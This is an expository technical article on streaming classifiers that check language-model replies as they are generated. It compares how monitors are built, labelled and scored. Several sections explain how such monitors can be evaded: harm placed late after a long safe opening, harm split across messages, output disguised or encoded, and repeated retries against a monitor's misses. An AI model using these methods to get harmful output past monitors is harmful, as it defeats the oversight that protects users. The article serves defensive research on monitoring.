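# Late, scattered and disguised harm as a way past monitors that check AI output as it is generated

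## How streaming monitors work and how harm can come late or in pieces

A streaming monitor is a classifier that scores a language model's reply as it is generated and can stop it partway through. Chatbot companies use these monitors as a last check on what reaches the user, because training a model to refuse harmful requests does not always work. The monitor has to judge an unfinished reply, which may begin with paragraphs of ordinary information and turn dangerous only near the end. A determined user can also arrange for the dangerous part to come in pieces or in a form that looks innocent. Some developers train their monitors to detect when a reply has become harmful, and others train them to predict that it will. It is hard to tell from published test scores which approach works better against people trying to evade the monitor, and much of the difficulty comes from how models produce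 text and how services deliver it.

### Why services show unfinished text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It uses the user's request and the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. OpenAI's *Streaming responses*, a guide for programmers, shows the start of a joke sent this way, with "Why", "don't", "scientists", "trust" and "atoms" arriving one after another in separate small messages, so the reader sees the whole question before the punchline arrives.

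Services stream text because long replies take a long time to generate. Microsoft describes the wait for a complete reply as the time to the first token plus the time per token multiplied by the number of tokens. If the first token takes half a second and each further token adds 20 milliseconds (invented figures), an 800-token reply takes about 16.5 seconds, but a user can start reading the streamed reply after half a second.

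Moderation gets in the way of streaming. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) points out that a classifier that needs the finished reply leaves a service with two options. It can hold the reply back until the check finishes, or it can show the text at once and accept an "exposure window" in which the user may already be reading something unsafe. *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) observes that withdrawing the reply afterwards does not help much, because the harmful text has already leaked. OpenAI's moderation scores, when a customer requests them along with a reply, arrive only after the full output is available.

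Cloud providers offer both options as settings. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes a synchronous mode, the default, which scans each portion of text before the user gets it, and an asynchronous mode, which sends the text immediately and scans it in the background. AWS warns that in asynchronous mode, users may receive inappropriate content until the scan catches up. In a 2024 version of *Content filtering*, Microsoft guaranteed that its asynchronous filter would send the signal to stop within about 1,000 characters of the offending text, or some 170 English words, which is enough for a short set of instructions.

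Checking small portions narrows the window without bringing back the whole delay. AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* sets a default of one check every 50 characters for its agents; a longer interval means fewer checks and bigger chunks. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks whole sentences and holds each one in a buffer until it passes. The model writes the next sentence while the monitor checks the current one, so the user waits noticeably only for the first. Monitors can also be fast enough to check every token. Kavumba and colleagues timed a range of monitors at 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds per decision, and even the slowest finished within the time that a small model (8 billion parameters) needs to produce one token.

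The window also depends on how the system is implemented. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a large red-teaming exercise at Anthropic, an authorised attempt to defeat a safeguard in order to measure its weaknesses. One participant's report at first appeared to show a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that defeats the safeguard across most harmful requests of a given kind. The result turned out to come from an implementation error that let participants receive up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the reply.

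### One monitored reply

*FreoStream*, a 2026 paper on streaming monitors, describes the basic procedure. At each step, the monitor takes the request, the prefix (the part of the reply generated so far) and the newest token, then returns a judgement (safe or unsafe) and an action (continue or block). The judgement is usually based on a score between 0 and 1. When the score reaches a threshold, the service stops the reply.

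Suppose a film site forbids its chatbot to reveal endings, and the chatbot writes: "The film is set in Norway, and the murderer turns out to be the gardener." Here are invented scores from two monitors, both with a threshold of 0.5.

| Prefix so far | Boundary detector | Forecasting monitor |
|---|---|---|
| The film is set in Norway, | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| … and the murderer | 0.03 | 0.35 |
| … turns out to be | 0.06 | 0.85 |
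| … the gardener | 0.97 | 0.98 |

Developers train a boundary detector to signal when the prefix has already become unsafe. Its score stays low through "turns out to be", because the prefix contains no spoiler yet, and jumps at "gardener". A forecasting monitor instead learns to estimate how likely the reply is to end up unsafe, given the prefix. Its score passes the threshold at "turns out to be", so generation stops before the model writes the spoiler. Qwen3Guard-Stream, the main point of comparison for Kavumba and colleagues, is a boundary detector. Their own system, StreamGuard, is a forecasting monitor that learns from sampled continuations of each prefix.

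Because it stops earlier, the forecasting monitor can cut off a harmless review. The chatbot might have gone on to write "turns out to be someone few viewers will suspect", which the boundary detector would have allowed. But if the service shows each token before its score comes back, the boundary detector can only block what follows "gardener", and the user will already have read the spoiler.

Neither monitor can take back a stop, so a single mistaken high score can cut off a safe reply. Longer replies have more chances of a false alarm, because under the usual scoring rule, stated in *NExT-Guard* (2026), a reply counts as unsafe if the monitor triggers at any time. If each check of a safe reply had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm, a reply with 500 checks would have a 39% chance of at least one, and a reply with 25 checks about 2.5%. The real gap is smaller because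 neighbouring prefixes share nearly all their text, so errors tend to occur together. Designers still guard against false alarms. Li and colleagues let the service choose a number *k* and stop the reply only after *k* tokens have scored as harmful, and Kavumba and colleagues mostly require two unsafe predictions in a row.

Yu and colleagues argue that monitors should check output sentence by sentence because single tokens carry too little meaning for stable decisions, but the figures leave room for doubt.

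The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), from a security laboratory at the Chinese company Ant Group, covers monitors that score every token. They flagged only about 0.01% of replies to ordinary questions in mathematics, coding and general knowledge, but those questions are far from any sensitive topic. Kavumba and colleagues' largest model falsely flagged 4.5% of safe replies that share vocabulary with unsafe requests.

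### Late, fragmented and disguised harm

Every streaming monitor relies on some regularity in how harmful replies look. Three strategies each take one of these regularities away.

Back-loaded harm is harmful content that follows a substantial innocuous opening. It breaks the assumption that early text is informative. That assumption usually holds on ordinary data because the onset, the point at which the content first becomes unsafe, tends to come almost at once. Kavumba and colleagues tested the timing of their monitor on 813 unsafe replies, and in 91% of them the unsafe sentence was the first one. According to the *SingProbe Technical Report*, most unsafe replies in existing safety datasets turn harmful near the start, so a classifier can look effective by reacting to the request or to a few early words. These findings are compatible with those of Li and colleagues, who found harmful words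 spread roughly evenly across the replies in their own dataset, because a reply that turns harmful in its first sentence and stays harmful has harmful words throughout.

A boundary detector only has to recognise harm when it appears, so a late onset does not in itself defeat it. But a long safe opening, full of background or disclaimers, may make it less sensitive. If a given opening nearly always leads to a safe ending, a forecasting monitor should predict a low chance of harm, and so it loses its advantage of warning early. Any remaining warning has to come from the request or from small signs in the opening.

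Fragmented harm is harmful content split into parts that each look harmless, within one message or across several. It breaks the assumption that one message contains all of the harm. A monitor that starts afresh with every reply cannot combine what a user collected over five replies, however accurately it judges each one. Within a single message, the parts may all be in the prefix, but the monitor still has to connect them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes such attacks on Anthropic's earlier monitors, in which users scattered a harmful request across a larger harmless context and left the model to put it together.

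Disguised output is harmful content encoded or reworded so that it looks harmless when read alone. It breaks the most basic assumption, that harmful text looks harmful. Cunningham and colleagues note that some disguised replies make no sense without the request that produced them, while many others remain readable on their own. Prediction offers no obvious help in the hard cases, because a forecasting monitor learns from a judge, a model that labels finished replies as safe or unsafe. If the judge misses the disguised harm, the monitor will miss it too. Users can also combine the strategies, and some attacks on Anthropic's earlier monitors used fragments in the input and disguise in the output. Such tricks usually make the model's answers worse, which limits their value to the attacker, but how much worse varies a good deal between tricks.

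### Late by accident and late by design

Harmful content can appear late in a reply without anyone intending it. A model may begin with history and definitions before it gets to the part it should have withheld, or write a long chain of reasoning in which, as Yu and colleagues put it, unsafe evidence accumulates gradually. Such replies vary as ordinary text does. A test set that samples them gives a fair estimate of how the monitor will do on similar replies.

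A monitor's average catch rate on a test set is a poor guide to how it performs on the kinds of reply it handles worst, or to how easily a person can find them. An adversary who wants a particular answer tries an approach, sees the reply stop, changes something and tries again, and keeps whatever works. Suppose a monitor catches 98% of replies that turn harmful late. If the lateness is accidental, two in a hundred get through. But a person who can make a hundred independent attempts against the same 2% miss rate has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once, and a method that worked once may well work again. Cunningham and colleagues observe that adversaries typically develop new attacks against defences that used to work, so even a test made of known attacks goes out of date.

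Test sets that place a safe opening in front of harmful text, such as the one in the *SingProbe Technical Report*, fall somewhere in between. Their makers delayed the harm on purpose but did not keep adjusting the examples until a particular monitor failed. A poor score is a bad sign for any deployment. A good score shows that the monitor can still detect harm after harmless text, though an adversary may find a way to prevent this. Red-teaming measures more directly whether an adversary can do so, often as an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that still yield harmful content.

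### How to read the scores

Most of the published numbers come from four counts. Suppose a monitor checks 1,000 replies, of which 100 are unsafe.

| | Monitor stops the reply | Monitor lets it finish | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe replies | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Safe replies | 45 | 855 | 900 |

Recall is the share of unsafe replies that the monitor stops, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Precision is the share of stopped replies that were unsafe, here 80 of 125, or 64%. F1 is twice the product of recall and precision divided by their sum, here 0.71, and it is high only if both are high. The false positive rate is the share of safe replies that the monitor stops, here 45 of 900, or 5%.

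Precision and F1 depend heavily on the mix of replies. If the same monitor checks 100,000 replies of which only 100 are unsafe, it stops the same 80 along with 4,995 safe ones, so precision falls below 2%. This is why operators watch the false positive rate so closely. If the safe replies are removed from the table, precision is automatically 100% because no safe reply can be flagged, and F1 rises to 0.89 even though the monitor hasn't changed. Kavumba and colleagues acknowledge that differences in F1 on their timing test reflect recall alone, because the test contains only unsafe replies. For streamed text, Yu and colleagues use a stricter false positive rate, which counts a safe reply as flagged if the monitor flags any prefix of it.

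Unlike these figures, AUC does not depend on the threshold. It is the area under the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate, and it equals the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe item scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ordering. The *SingProbe Technical Report* gives two versions. Reply-level AUC takes the highest score in each reply and measures how often unsafe replies outrank safe ones. Token-level AUC compares each token's score with a label for that token, and tokens in the safe opening of an unsafe reply count as safe.

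That last convention matters for comparing the two kinds of monitor. If a forecasting monitor correctly raises its score before the onset, its token-level AUC falls. Kavumba and colleagues instead sort stops into on time, late and missed, and count any stop up to the end of the first unsafe sentence as on time, even one at the first word. The same early alarm therefore improves the monitor's result on their measure.

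## Finding the point where a reply becomes unsafe: Qwen3Guard-Stream, SCM and SentGuard

To train a boundary detector, developers need unsafe replies marked at the point where they become unsafe. Publicly available safety datasets rarely mark this point, and most give only one label for the whole reply. Marking tens of thousands of replies by hand is slow and expensive.

The easiest way to avoid labelling tokens individually is to copy the reply's label onto each one. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ADTGuard*, object that this marks the harmless openings of unsafe replies as unsafe. In one of their experiments, a monitor trained with copied labels wrongly flagged 137 safe replies in a test set and missed 10 unsafe ones. They then adjusted the labels over five passes through the training data, shifting them towards the places where the monitor's own score had risen. The new version flagged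 38 safe replies and missed 31 unsafe ones, and F1 rose from 0.88 to 0.94.

Labelling only the last token causes the opposite problem. In *Run One, Get Two*, Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar (2026) tried this with a small monitor, setting its threshold to flag at most 5% of safe replies. It caught 19.9% of unsafe replies as they streamed, and 83.5% after they added labels at 128 points inside each reply. Its F1 on finished replies hardly changed, so a good score on finished text is weak evidence of how well a monitor will do on a stream.

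Qwen3Guard-Stream, the Streaming Content Monitor (SCM) and SentGuard differ in how they get labels for parts of a reply and in their rules for when to stop it.

### Qwen3Guard-Stream: two tests for one boundary

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a family of monitors. Qwen3Guard-Gen reads a finished text and writes a verdict, while Qwen3Guard-Stream scores a reply token by token. Both use three labels: safe, unsafe, and controversial, which covers content whose harmfulness depends on the context or on the service's policy. Controversial content counts as unsafe in strict mode and safe in loose mode.

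The team starts with a reply already labelled unsafe or controversial and looks for the token that made it so. For each token, several language models continue the prefix that ends there, and Qwen3Guard-Gen judges the completed replies. The prefix meets the first condition if at least 85% of these rollouts are judged unsafe or controversial. The team chose 85% because results at that threshold agreed well with human labels in pilot experiments.

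Rollouts alone would put the boundary too early. In the film example, nearly every continuation of "the murderer turns out to be" gives away the ending, although the prefix does not. The method therefore also requires a much larger model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, to classify the prefix as unsafe, with instructions to judge it by itself and not guess what comes next. The boundary is the smallest *i* for which *s(i)*, the share of bad rollouts from the prefix ending at token *i*, is at least 0.85 and the larger model classifies that prefix as unsafe. That token and all later ones take the reply's label, and all earlier ones count as safe. In the film example, the boundary falls on "gardener".

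Qwen3Guard-Stream is therefore a boundary detector whose labels already depend on sampled continuations, and it differs from a forecasting monitor only in degree. The continuations can move the boundary later than the verifying model alone would put it, for instance when a reply quotes a dangerous myth and most continuations go on to debunk it. They can never move it ahead of the point where the text itself looks unsafe. StreamGuard, the forecasting monitor that Kavumba and colleagues compare with it, is trained to predict the estimated risk itself, so its target can rise before any harm appears.

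The *SingProbe Technical Report* points out that these labels take a lot of computation to produce. With ten rollouts per prefix (an invented figure), a 300-token reply would need 3,000 rollouts and a verdict on each.

The monitor is a Qwen3 language model with two small classifiers attached to its last layer, one for the user's request and one for the reply. The reply classifier learns from every token, and the training loss is an average over all of them, with no extra weight on the point where the reply becomes unsafe. A monitor that reacts five tokens late on a 300-token reply still labels 295 tokens correctly, so training only mildly penalizes the delay.

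Qwen3Guard-Stream triggers only when it judges two consecutive tokens unsafe or controversial. The team calls this debouncing, after the circuits that ignore the flicker of a mechanical switch. It removes isolated false alarms but adds at least one token of delay.

The streaming version's average F1 on English replies is 1.9 to 2.8 points lower, depending on model size, than that of Qwen3Guard-Gen, which sees the whole text. To test timing, human annotators marked the first unsafe or controversial sentence in the 813 replies that Kavumba and colleagues later reused. In nearly 86% of them, the first token that Qwen3Guard-Stream flagged was inside the marked sentence. But the marked sentence is the first one in 91% of these replies, so a monitor that flagged every reply at the second token, regardless of content, would score about 91%.

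The comparison only means something next to a false positive rate, and Zibakhsh and colleagues supply one for the smallest version (0.6 billion parameters).

| Share of safe replies the threshold may flag | Unsafe replies caught | First flag inside the unsafe sentence or passage | Median delay after onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 84.7% | 77.1% | 7 tokens |
| 1% | 61.0% | 43.3% | 17 tokens |

Zibakhsh and colleagues set those thresholds on one collection of safe replies. On safe replies from another collection, the monitor flagged 8.6% and 1.9%. They add that the two-token rule may cause part of the delay, since their own monitor stops at a single high score and reacts sooner.

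Unsafe content is harder to catch in reasoning traces, the long working notes that some models write before answering. In 569 replies that included these traces, Qwen3Guard-Stream caught the unsafe content within the first 128 tokens about 66.8% of the time. The Qwen team attributes this to the informal, loosely structured style of the traces.

### SCM: counting harmful words

Li and colleagues, at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, addressed a different problem, which was that services often used classifiers trained on finished replies to check unfinished ones. To measure the effect, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on whole replies and then ran it on growing prefixes. It caught 98% of harmful replies but also stopped 37% of harmless ones. Its training had included no half-finished text, and its errors in this test were mostly false alarms.

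To address this, Li and colleagues built FineHarm, a dataset with labels on individual words. They collected requests and replies from WildGuard, a public safety dataset, and generated more harmful replies with a model that lacked safety training. They used a vote among three existing moderation tools to decide whether each new reply was harmful. A language model then split every reply into sentences and labelled each one, and the researchers discarded replies whose sentence labels contradicted the overall label. Finally, they used software that identifies parts of speech to label the content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives) in each harmful sentence as harmful. Words such as "of" and "the" were labelled harmless, as was everything in harmless sentences.

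The resulting dataset has about 29,000 request–reply pairs, 12,837 of them harmful. Even when both the request and the reply are harmful, only 46% of the reply's sentences and 33% of its words are labelled harmful. The labelling rule is crude, since a noun in a harmful sentence can be innocent, and Ant Group's *SingProbe Technical Report* criticises the resulting labels. Li and colleagues chose the rule after trying two subtler methods, but monitors trained on the labels from those methods did worse. One method compared the word probabilities of a safety-trained model with those of an uncensored one, and the other had a language model delete words until the reply was harmless.

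SCM learns from the word labels and the reply labels together. During training it has two scorers: one rates each token, and the other rates the whole reply from its last token. The loss has three parts:

L = α · L_token + (1 − α) · L_reply + β · L_logic

The first two penalise wrong scores for tokens and for the reply, and α and β set the balance. The third ties the scorers together through the logical rule that if a reply is harmful, at least one of its tokens must be. If *r* is the predicted probability that the reply is harmful and *m* is the highest token score, the rule holds to degree 1 − *r* + *r·m*, and the penalty is the negative logarithm of that value. For example, when *r* is 0.9 and the highest token score is 0.2, the rule holds to degree 0.28 and the penalty is 1.27. If the highest token score is 0.95 instead, the penalty drops to 0.05.

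Because the rule runs in only one direction, the penalty vanishes when *r* is near zero, whatever the tokens score. SCM therefore relies on the token labels to avoid flagging harmless replies. Without the logic term, the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless replies fell from 97.9 to 92.5 in the 1.5-billion-parameter version, but by only about one point in the other two sizes. After training, Li and colleagues remove the reply scorer because it reads the last token, which a live monitor doesn't have yet.

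SCM stops a reply once it detects *k* harmful tokens, which need not be consecutive. This suits its labels, which often have harmless function words between the harmful ones. As *k* rises, precision climbs from about 0.84 to 0.98 and recall falls from about 0.99 to 0.91. Li and colleagues suggest a low *k* for children's services and a higher one for customer support, where false alarms irritate people. They used *k* = 4 for their main results.

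With that setting, the three sizes of SCM reached average F1 scores between 95.6 and 97.9, matching or beating models of the same size that read the whole reply. SCM stopped about half of the harmful replies within the first 10% of their tokens and over 80% within the first 30%. On average, it stopped them after 18% of their tokens. That average covers only the harmful replies that SCM stopped, although Li and colleagues summarise the results as performance above 95% after seeing only 18% of the tokens. SCM has to read a harmless reply to the end before it can clear it.

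If onsets were spread evenly through the replies, a monitor that waited for harm could not stop before the halfway point on average. Since SCM stops about 18% of the way through on average, either most replies in FineHarm turn harmful early, or SCM often reacts before they do, perhaps to the request or to a compliant opening. In both cases the test provides little evidence about late harm. The average could also hide a good deal of late harm. If SCM stopped nine replies in ten at 11% and the tenth at 80%, the mean would still be about 18%.

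A percentage is also an awkward measure of exposure, because a user can learn a lot from a small part of a reply. The harmful replies in FineHarm average a little over 400 words, so 18% of a typical one is about 75 words.

FineHarm does contain some delayed harm. In one published example, the reply sorts a list of numbers and writes a poem before it reaches the request it should have refused. Li and colleagues also noticed that SCM responds to turning points, such as a "However" between a paragraph of condemnation and the instructions that follow. This cue is useful when the harm comes late by accident, but a user who wants it to come late can ask for a reply without the "However".

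### SentGuard: checking a sentence before showing it

SentGuard is a 4-billion-parameter language model that reads the request and the reply so far, then writes a verdict of safe, uncertain or unsafe. Yu and colleagues trained it on StreamSafe, a dataset of about 62,000 labelled conversations, most of them cut off partway. The full conversations come partly from simulated harmful requests, each answered once safely and once unsafely, and partly from the public dataset Aegis 2.0. Some conversations include the replying model's reasoning as well as its answer.

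Annotations mark the first sentence with unsafe evidence in each unsafe reply. Yu and colleagues cut the reply just before that sentence, and often once more at a random earlier point, and label these prefixes safe. They also cut it at up to three points from that sentence on, and label these prefixes and the full reply unsafe. Most of the training examples from unsafe replies therefore end close to where the unsafe content begins. From each safe reply, they use one early prefix and the full text.

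A single unsafe verdict triggers SentGuard, and the main tests also counted uncertain verdicts as unsafe. StreamSafe defines "uncertain" as text that shows signs of risk without enough evidence for a firm judgement. Stopping on such text brings SentGuard closer to forecasting harm, as the rollouts do for Qwen3Guard-Stream.

A separate mechanism, the buffer, holds back each sentence until it passes the check. If a sentence fails, generation stops and the user never sees that sentence. A check took 36 milliseconds on average, and a model that writes 160 tokens a second needs about 62 milliseconds for the next ten tokens, so every check except the last finishes while the model is still writing. Yu and colleagues estimate that this adds a total delay of 36 milliseconds to a typical reply, compared with 576 if the model had to pause for each of 16 checks.

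The software splits text at commas as well as full stops, and the resulting "sentences" average about ten tokens. It doesn't treat code or web addresses specially, so a long stretch without punctuation would stay in the buffer until a punctuation mark arrived or the reply ended.

The best-known result comes from WildGuardTest, a public set of labelled requests and replies. The table shows how many unsafe replies each monitor caught within the first two sentences, and how many safe replies it flagged at any point.

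| Monitor | Unsafe replies caught within two sentences | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| SentGuard | 88.73% | 4.49% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen (8B) | 71.48% | 7.93% |
| WildGuard (7B) | 71.48% | 10.95% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream (8B) | 52.82% | 4.00% |

SentGuard caught more unsafe replies and flagged fewer safe ones than the two runners-up, both built to check finished replies. Its false positive rate averaged 7.41% over five benchmarks but reached 15.20% on one of them, Safe-RLHF.

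This does not directly support Yu and colleagues' case for checking by sentence, because Qwen3Guard-Gen and WildGuard also received the text one sentence at a time. The training data made a larger difference. When Yu and colleagues trained SentGuard only on full conversations, it caught 61.27% within two sentences, fewer than either runner-up. The rest of its detections within two sentences came from adding prefixes cut around the onset to the training data.

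The measure also counts sentences from the start of the reply rather than from the onset of harm. A reply that turns harmful in its tenth sentence can count as caught within two sentences only if the monitor stops it eight sentences too soon. The 88.73% result therefore means either that most unsafe replies in WildGuardTest are recognizably unsafe within roughly the first 20 tokens, or that SentGuard uses the request to help it judge the reply. SentGuard is instructed to judge only the reply, but it also reads the request.

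Wei and colleagues later retrained SentGuard and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream on the same data and got the opposite ranking, with Qwen3Guard-Stream scoring a higher streaming F1 on all five datasets. The largest gaps, of six and ten points, came on two datasets where both monitors checked every ten tokens, which is not how SentGuard normally works. On the other three, where each monitor used its own schedule, Qwen3Guard-Stream led by between 0.5 and 2.7 points, but it has twice as many parameters. The evidence that SentGuard is more accurate is therefore weak, though it may still stop earlier, which streaming F1 does not measure.

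### A long safe opening, then a spoiler

Suppose the film site's chatbot writes 200 words about the cast, the director and the Norwegian scenery, followed by "In the last scene the gardener confesses to the murder, and the inspector lets him go." Suppose also that each word is one token and that all three monitors detect the spoiler as soon as "confesses" arrives. From that word on, Qwen3Guard-Stream scores every word as unsafe, SCM scores only the content words as harmful, and SentGuard gives its verdict at the comma.

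The table shows how much of the spoiler the user reads under each stopping rule, first if the service releases text as it arrives, subject only to the monitor's checks, and then if it buffers each clause until the clause passes.

| Stopping rule | No clause buffer | With a clause buffer |
|---|---|---|
| Two unsafe words in a row (Qwen3Guard-Stream) | "confesses" | nothing |
| Four harmful words in total (SCM) | "confesses to the murder, and the inspector" | "confesses to the murder" |
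| One unsafe verdict on a clause (SentGuard) | "confesses to the murder" | nothing |

Without a buffer, the user sees the ending under all three rules. Qwen3Guard-Stream stops at "to", but "confesses" is already on the screen. SCM reaches its fourth harmful word at "lets". SentGuard stops the reply sooner than SCM, but the user sees the whole first clause before the check starts, along with anything the model writes while the check runs.

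The buffer helps most when the rule can trigger within a single clause. It helps Qwen3Guard-Stream as much as it helps SentGuard, and a service could combine the two. It helps SCM less, because the first clause contains only two harmful words after the onset and so passes. Setting *k* to 2 would close that gap but cause more false alarms.

The long opening also affects the rules differently. SCM's count never resets, so a stray high score on "murder" in a plot summary still counts 150 words later. Suppose each token of a safe 400-token reply had an independent 1% chance of a false high score. A rule that needs four such scores anywhere in the reply would stop it 57% of the time, and a rule that needs two in a row would stop it about 4% of the time. Real errors cluster, which narrows the difference. But if the opening makes the monitor less sensitive, so that it flags only every third word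 of the harmful part, the two-in-a-row rule never stops the reply, while the running count eventually reaches its limit.

All of this assumes that the monitor recognises the spoiler. If the 200 harmless words lower its scores so far that the last sentence passes as more background, the monitor will judge each buffered clause safe and the service will release it. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that buffering does not remove all exposure, since a service cannot take back text it released before a later unsafe verdict. A larger buffer would help in that case, because the verdict could arrive before the text is released. It would not help if the monitor never recognises the spoiler, because the service would still show the user all 216 words even if it held the entire reply until the end.

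## Predicting harm from the text so far: StreamGuard

StreamGuard, a monitor built by Kavumba and colleagues, forecasts whether a reply will become harmful, so it could in principle stop the reply before any harmful text appears. It modestly outperforms Qwen3Guard-Stream on a test in which most replies turn unsafe in their first sentence, but this is weak evidence about how it would perform on replies that begin with a long safe passage. The way StreamGuard defines risk gives some reason to expect a smaller advantage on those replies.

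### What StreamGuard learns to estimate

Call the request *x*, the prefix *p* and the text that completes the reply *c*. A judge gives the finished reply a score *J* between 0 (safe) and 1 (unsafe). The future risk of the prefix is the average of that score over all possible continuations, weighted by how probable each one is:

R(x, p) = E[ J(x, p + c) ]

Before the model has written anything, R is the risk of the request alone. Once harm has appeared and the judge detects it, almost every continuation leaves the reply harmful, so R is close to 1. At the last token, the reply is complete and R equals the judge's verdict. The alarms from a perfect forecasting monitor and a perfect boundary detector can therefore differ only before the onset of harm.

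Nobody can average over every continuation, so Kavumba and colleagues estimate R with rollouts. Four language models (Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 with 7 and 72 billion) each continue the prefix four times. A version of Qwen3Guard judges the 16 completed replies in strict mode, and the training target is the mean of its scores. Here are invented results for the film site's prefix "The film is set in Norway, and the murderer turns out to be":

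| Model that continues the prefix | Continuations that give away the ending |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8B | 4 of 4 |
| Llama 3, 70B | 3 of 4 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 2 of 4 |
| Qwen2.5, 72B | 3 of 4 |

Twelve of the 16 reveal the ending, so the target is 0.75. Qwen3Guard-Stream's labelling method would mark the same prefix as safe, because 75% is below its 85% cut-off and the prefix does not yet name anyone.

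Like Qwen3Guard-Stream, StreamGuard is a language model with a small classifier on its last layer, which gives each token a score *v* between 0 and 1. Training moves *v* towards the target *r*. The standard loss for a target of this kind is the cross-entropy:

loss = −r · log v − (1 − r) · log(1 − v)

This is lowest when *v* equals *r*, so the best score for the film prefix is 0.75. In use, a score above 0.5 counts as unsafe by default.

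On datasets with long replies, Kavumba and colleagues save on rollouts by computing targets densely at the start of each reply and more sparsely later. This seems to hurt performance little, since a version with a target at only about every eighth token did as well as the main version on their timing test.

StreamGuard also runs rollouts only for unsafe requests, on the grounds that only those lead to unsafe replies. This is roughly true for ordinary traffic, but the restriction leaves the training targets with almost no examples of requests that look safe and still lead to harm, such as those a person would send after dividing a harmful task into innocent questions.

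### Final labels aim at the same forecast

Copying each reply's final label onto all of its prefixes takes less computation as a way to train a forecasting monitor, and Sharma and colleagues used this method for Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. Kavumba and colleagues distinguish StreamGuard from this approach because StreamGuard's targets come from many possible endings and a final label records only one, though the difference is smaller than it sounds.

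Suppose that the endings of the stored replies come from the same distribution as the rollouts, and that the same judge labels both. Let *z* be the final label of a reply, 1 if unsafe and 0 if safe. Averaged over all replies that begin with a given prefix, the loss for a score *v* is:

−E[z] · log v − (1 − E[z]) · log(1 − v)

Only the average of *z* matters here, and that average is R by definition, so the loss is lowest at v = R. The mean of 16 rollout scores also has expected value R, so replacing *z* with it gives the same expression and the same best score. Squared error would lead to the same result.

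For example, if ten training replies share an opening and three of them end in harm, the average loss is 0.76 at a score of 0.1, 0.61 at 0.3 and 0.69 at 0.5. The loss is lowest at 0.3, although no single reply was labelled 0.3.

Rollouts mainly reduce noise. When the true risk is 0.3, a single final label has a standard deviation of 0.46, compared with 0.11 for the mean of 16 independent rollouts. Errors in final labels are also correlated, because all prefixes of a reply get the same label, so one unusual ending can push the labels of several hundred prefixes in the same direction. Rollouts should help a good deal when there are too few varied replies for these errors to average out.

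The two methods give different results when the stored endings are unrepresentative, as they often are in safety datasets, because dataset builders like a balance of safe and unsafe replies. Suppose half of the stored replies to a certain kind of request are harmful, although the models in use would answer it harmfully one time in ten. A monitor trained on final labels would then learn a risk of 0.5 at the start of the reply, while one trained on rollouts from those models would learn 0.1. This may be part of why Wei and colleagues got so many false alarms from copied labels. Rollouts also let the developer choose which models write the endings, which is an advantage only if those models resemble the one that the monitor will check.

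Kavumba and colleagues did not train StreamGuard on final labels for comparison, so their results do not show how much the rollouts contribute. One of their experiments does suggest that sampling noise was no longer the main problem. A version trained on 32 rollouts from two models stopped 90.3% of unsafe replies on time, while the main version, trained on 16 rollouts from four models, stopped 92.6%. Doubling the number of rollouts should have helped if noise had been holding the monitor back, but the choice of models apparently mattered more.

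The *SingProbe Technical Report* comes a little closer to the missing comparison. Its baseline, Vanilla, is trained on final labels and gives every token of a reply equal weight. SingProbe uses the same data, base model and architecture, but gives more weight to tokens that already score as risky, so the harmless opening of an unsafe reply counts for less. Over eight ordinary test sets, average F1 on finished replies was 0.854 for Vanilla and 0.873 for SingProbe. This comparison involves no rollouts, but it suggests that training on final labels with equal weights produces a usable monitor that a developer can improve on.

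Ant Group justifies the weighting with the same objection that Wei and colleagues raised to copied labels. The objection is fair for a monitor that should mark harm already present. For a monitor that forecasts harm, copied labels are noisy but not wrong. Harmful replies push the score for an opening up, safe replies with similar openings pull it down, and in representative data the score settles at the true risk.

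### The test on 813 unsafe replies

For the Qwen team's 813 unsafe replies, a stop counts as on time if it comes by the end of the first unsafe sentence. The table compares StreamGuard with Qwen3Guard-Stream in strict mode, first at 8 billion parameters and then using a smaller version of StreamGuard built on Qwen3, the model family Qwen3Guard-Stream is also built on.

| Monitor | On time | Late | Missed |
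|---|---|---|---|
| StreamGuard (Llama 3, 8B) | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream (8B) | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% |
| StreamGuard (Qwen3, 0.6B) | 92.3% | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream (0.6B) | 88.3% | 2.1% | 9.6% |

At the larger size, StreamGuard stopped about 22 more replies on time than the boundary detector and missed about 24 fewer. The share of late stops, which a monitor that predicts harm would be expected to reduce, did not fall at either size. The improvement was almost entirely in replies that the boundary detector never flagged, so the totals show a gain in recall. They don't rule out a gain in speed, because some late stops may have become timely while some misses became late stops.

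The smaller pair is the better comparison because the two monitors are the same size and come from the same model family. They also flagged nearly the same share of safe replies (7.2% for StreamGuard, 7.1% for Qwen3Guard-Stream) on XSTest, a test set whose safe replies use similar words to unsafe ones. StreamGuard's lead at this size is therefore unlikely to come from a different backbone or a greater tendency to flag replies.

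Different training data remain a possible explanation for the difference in results between StreamGuard and Qwen3Guard. Kavumba and colleagues trained StreamGuard on four public, mainly English datasets, namely WildGuard, Aegis 2.0, BeaverTails and ToxicChat. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the Qwen team trained the generative version of Qwen3Guard on 1.19 million samples in many languages, only about 22% of them English. The team drew its timing test partly from public benchmarks, including the test portions of WildGuard, Aegis 2.0 and BeaverTails, so StreamGuard had trained on text much like part of the test. Isolating the effect of forecasting would require training the same model twice on the same replies, once with boundary labels and once with forecast targets.

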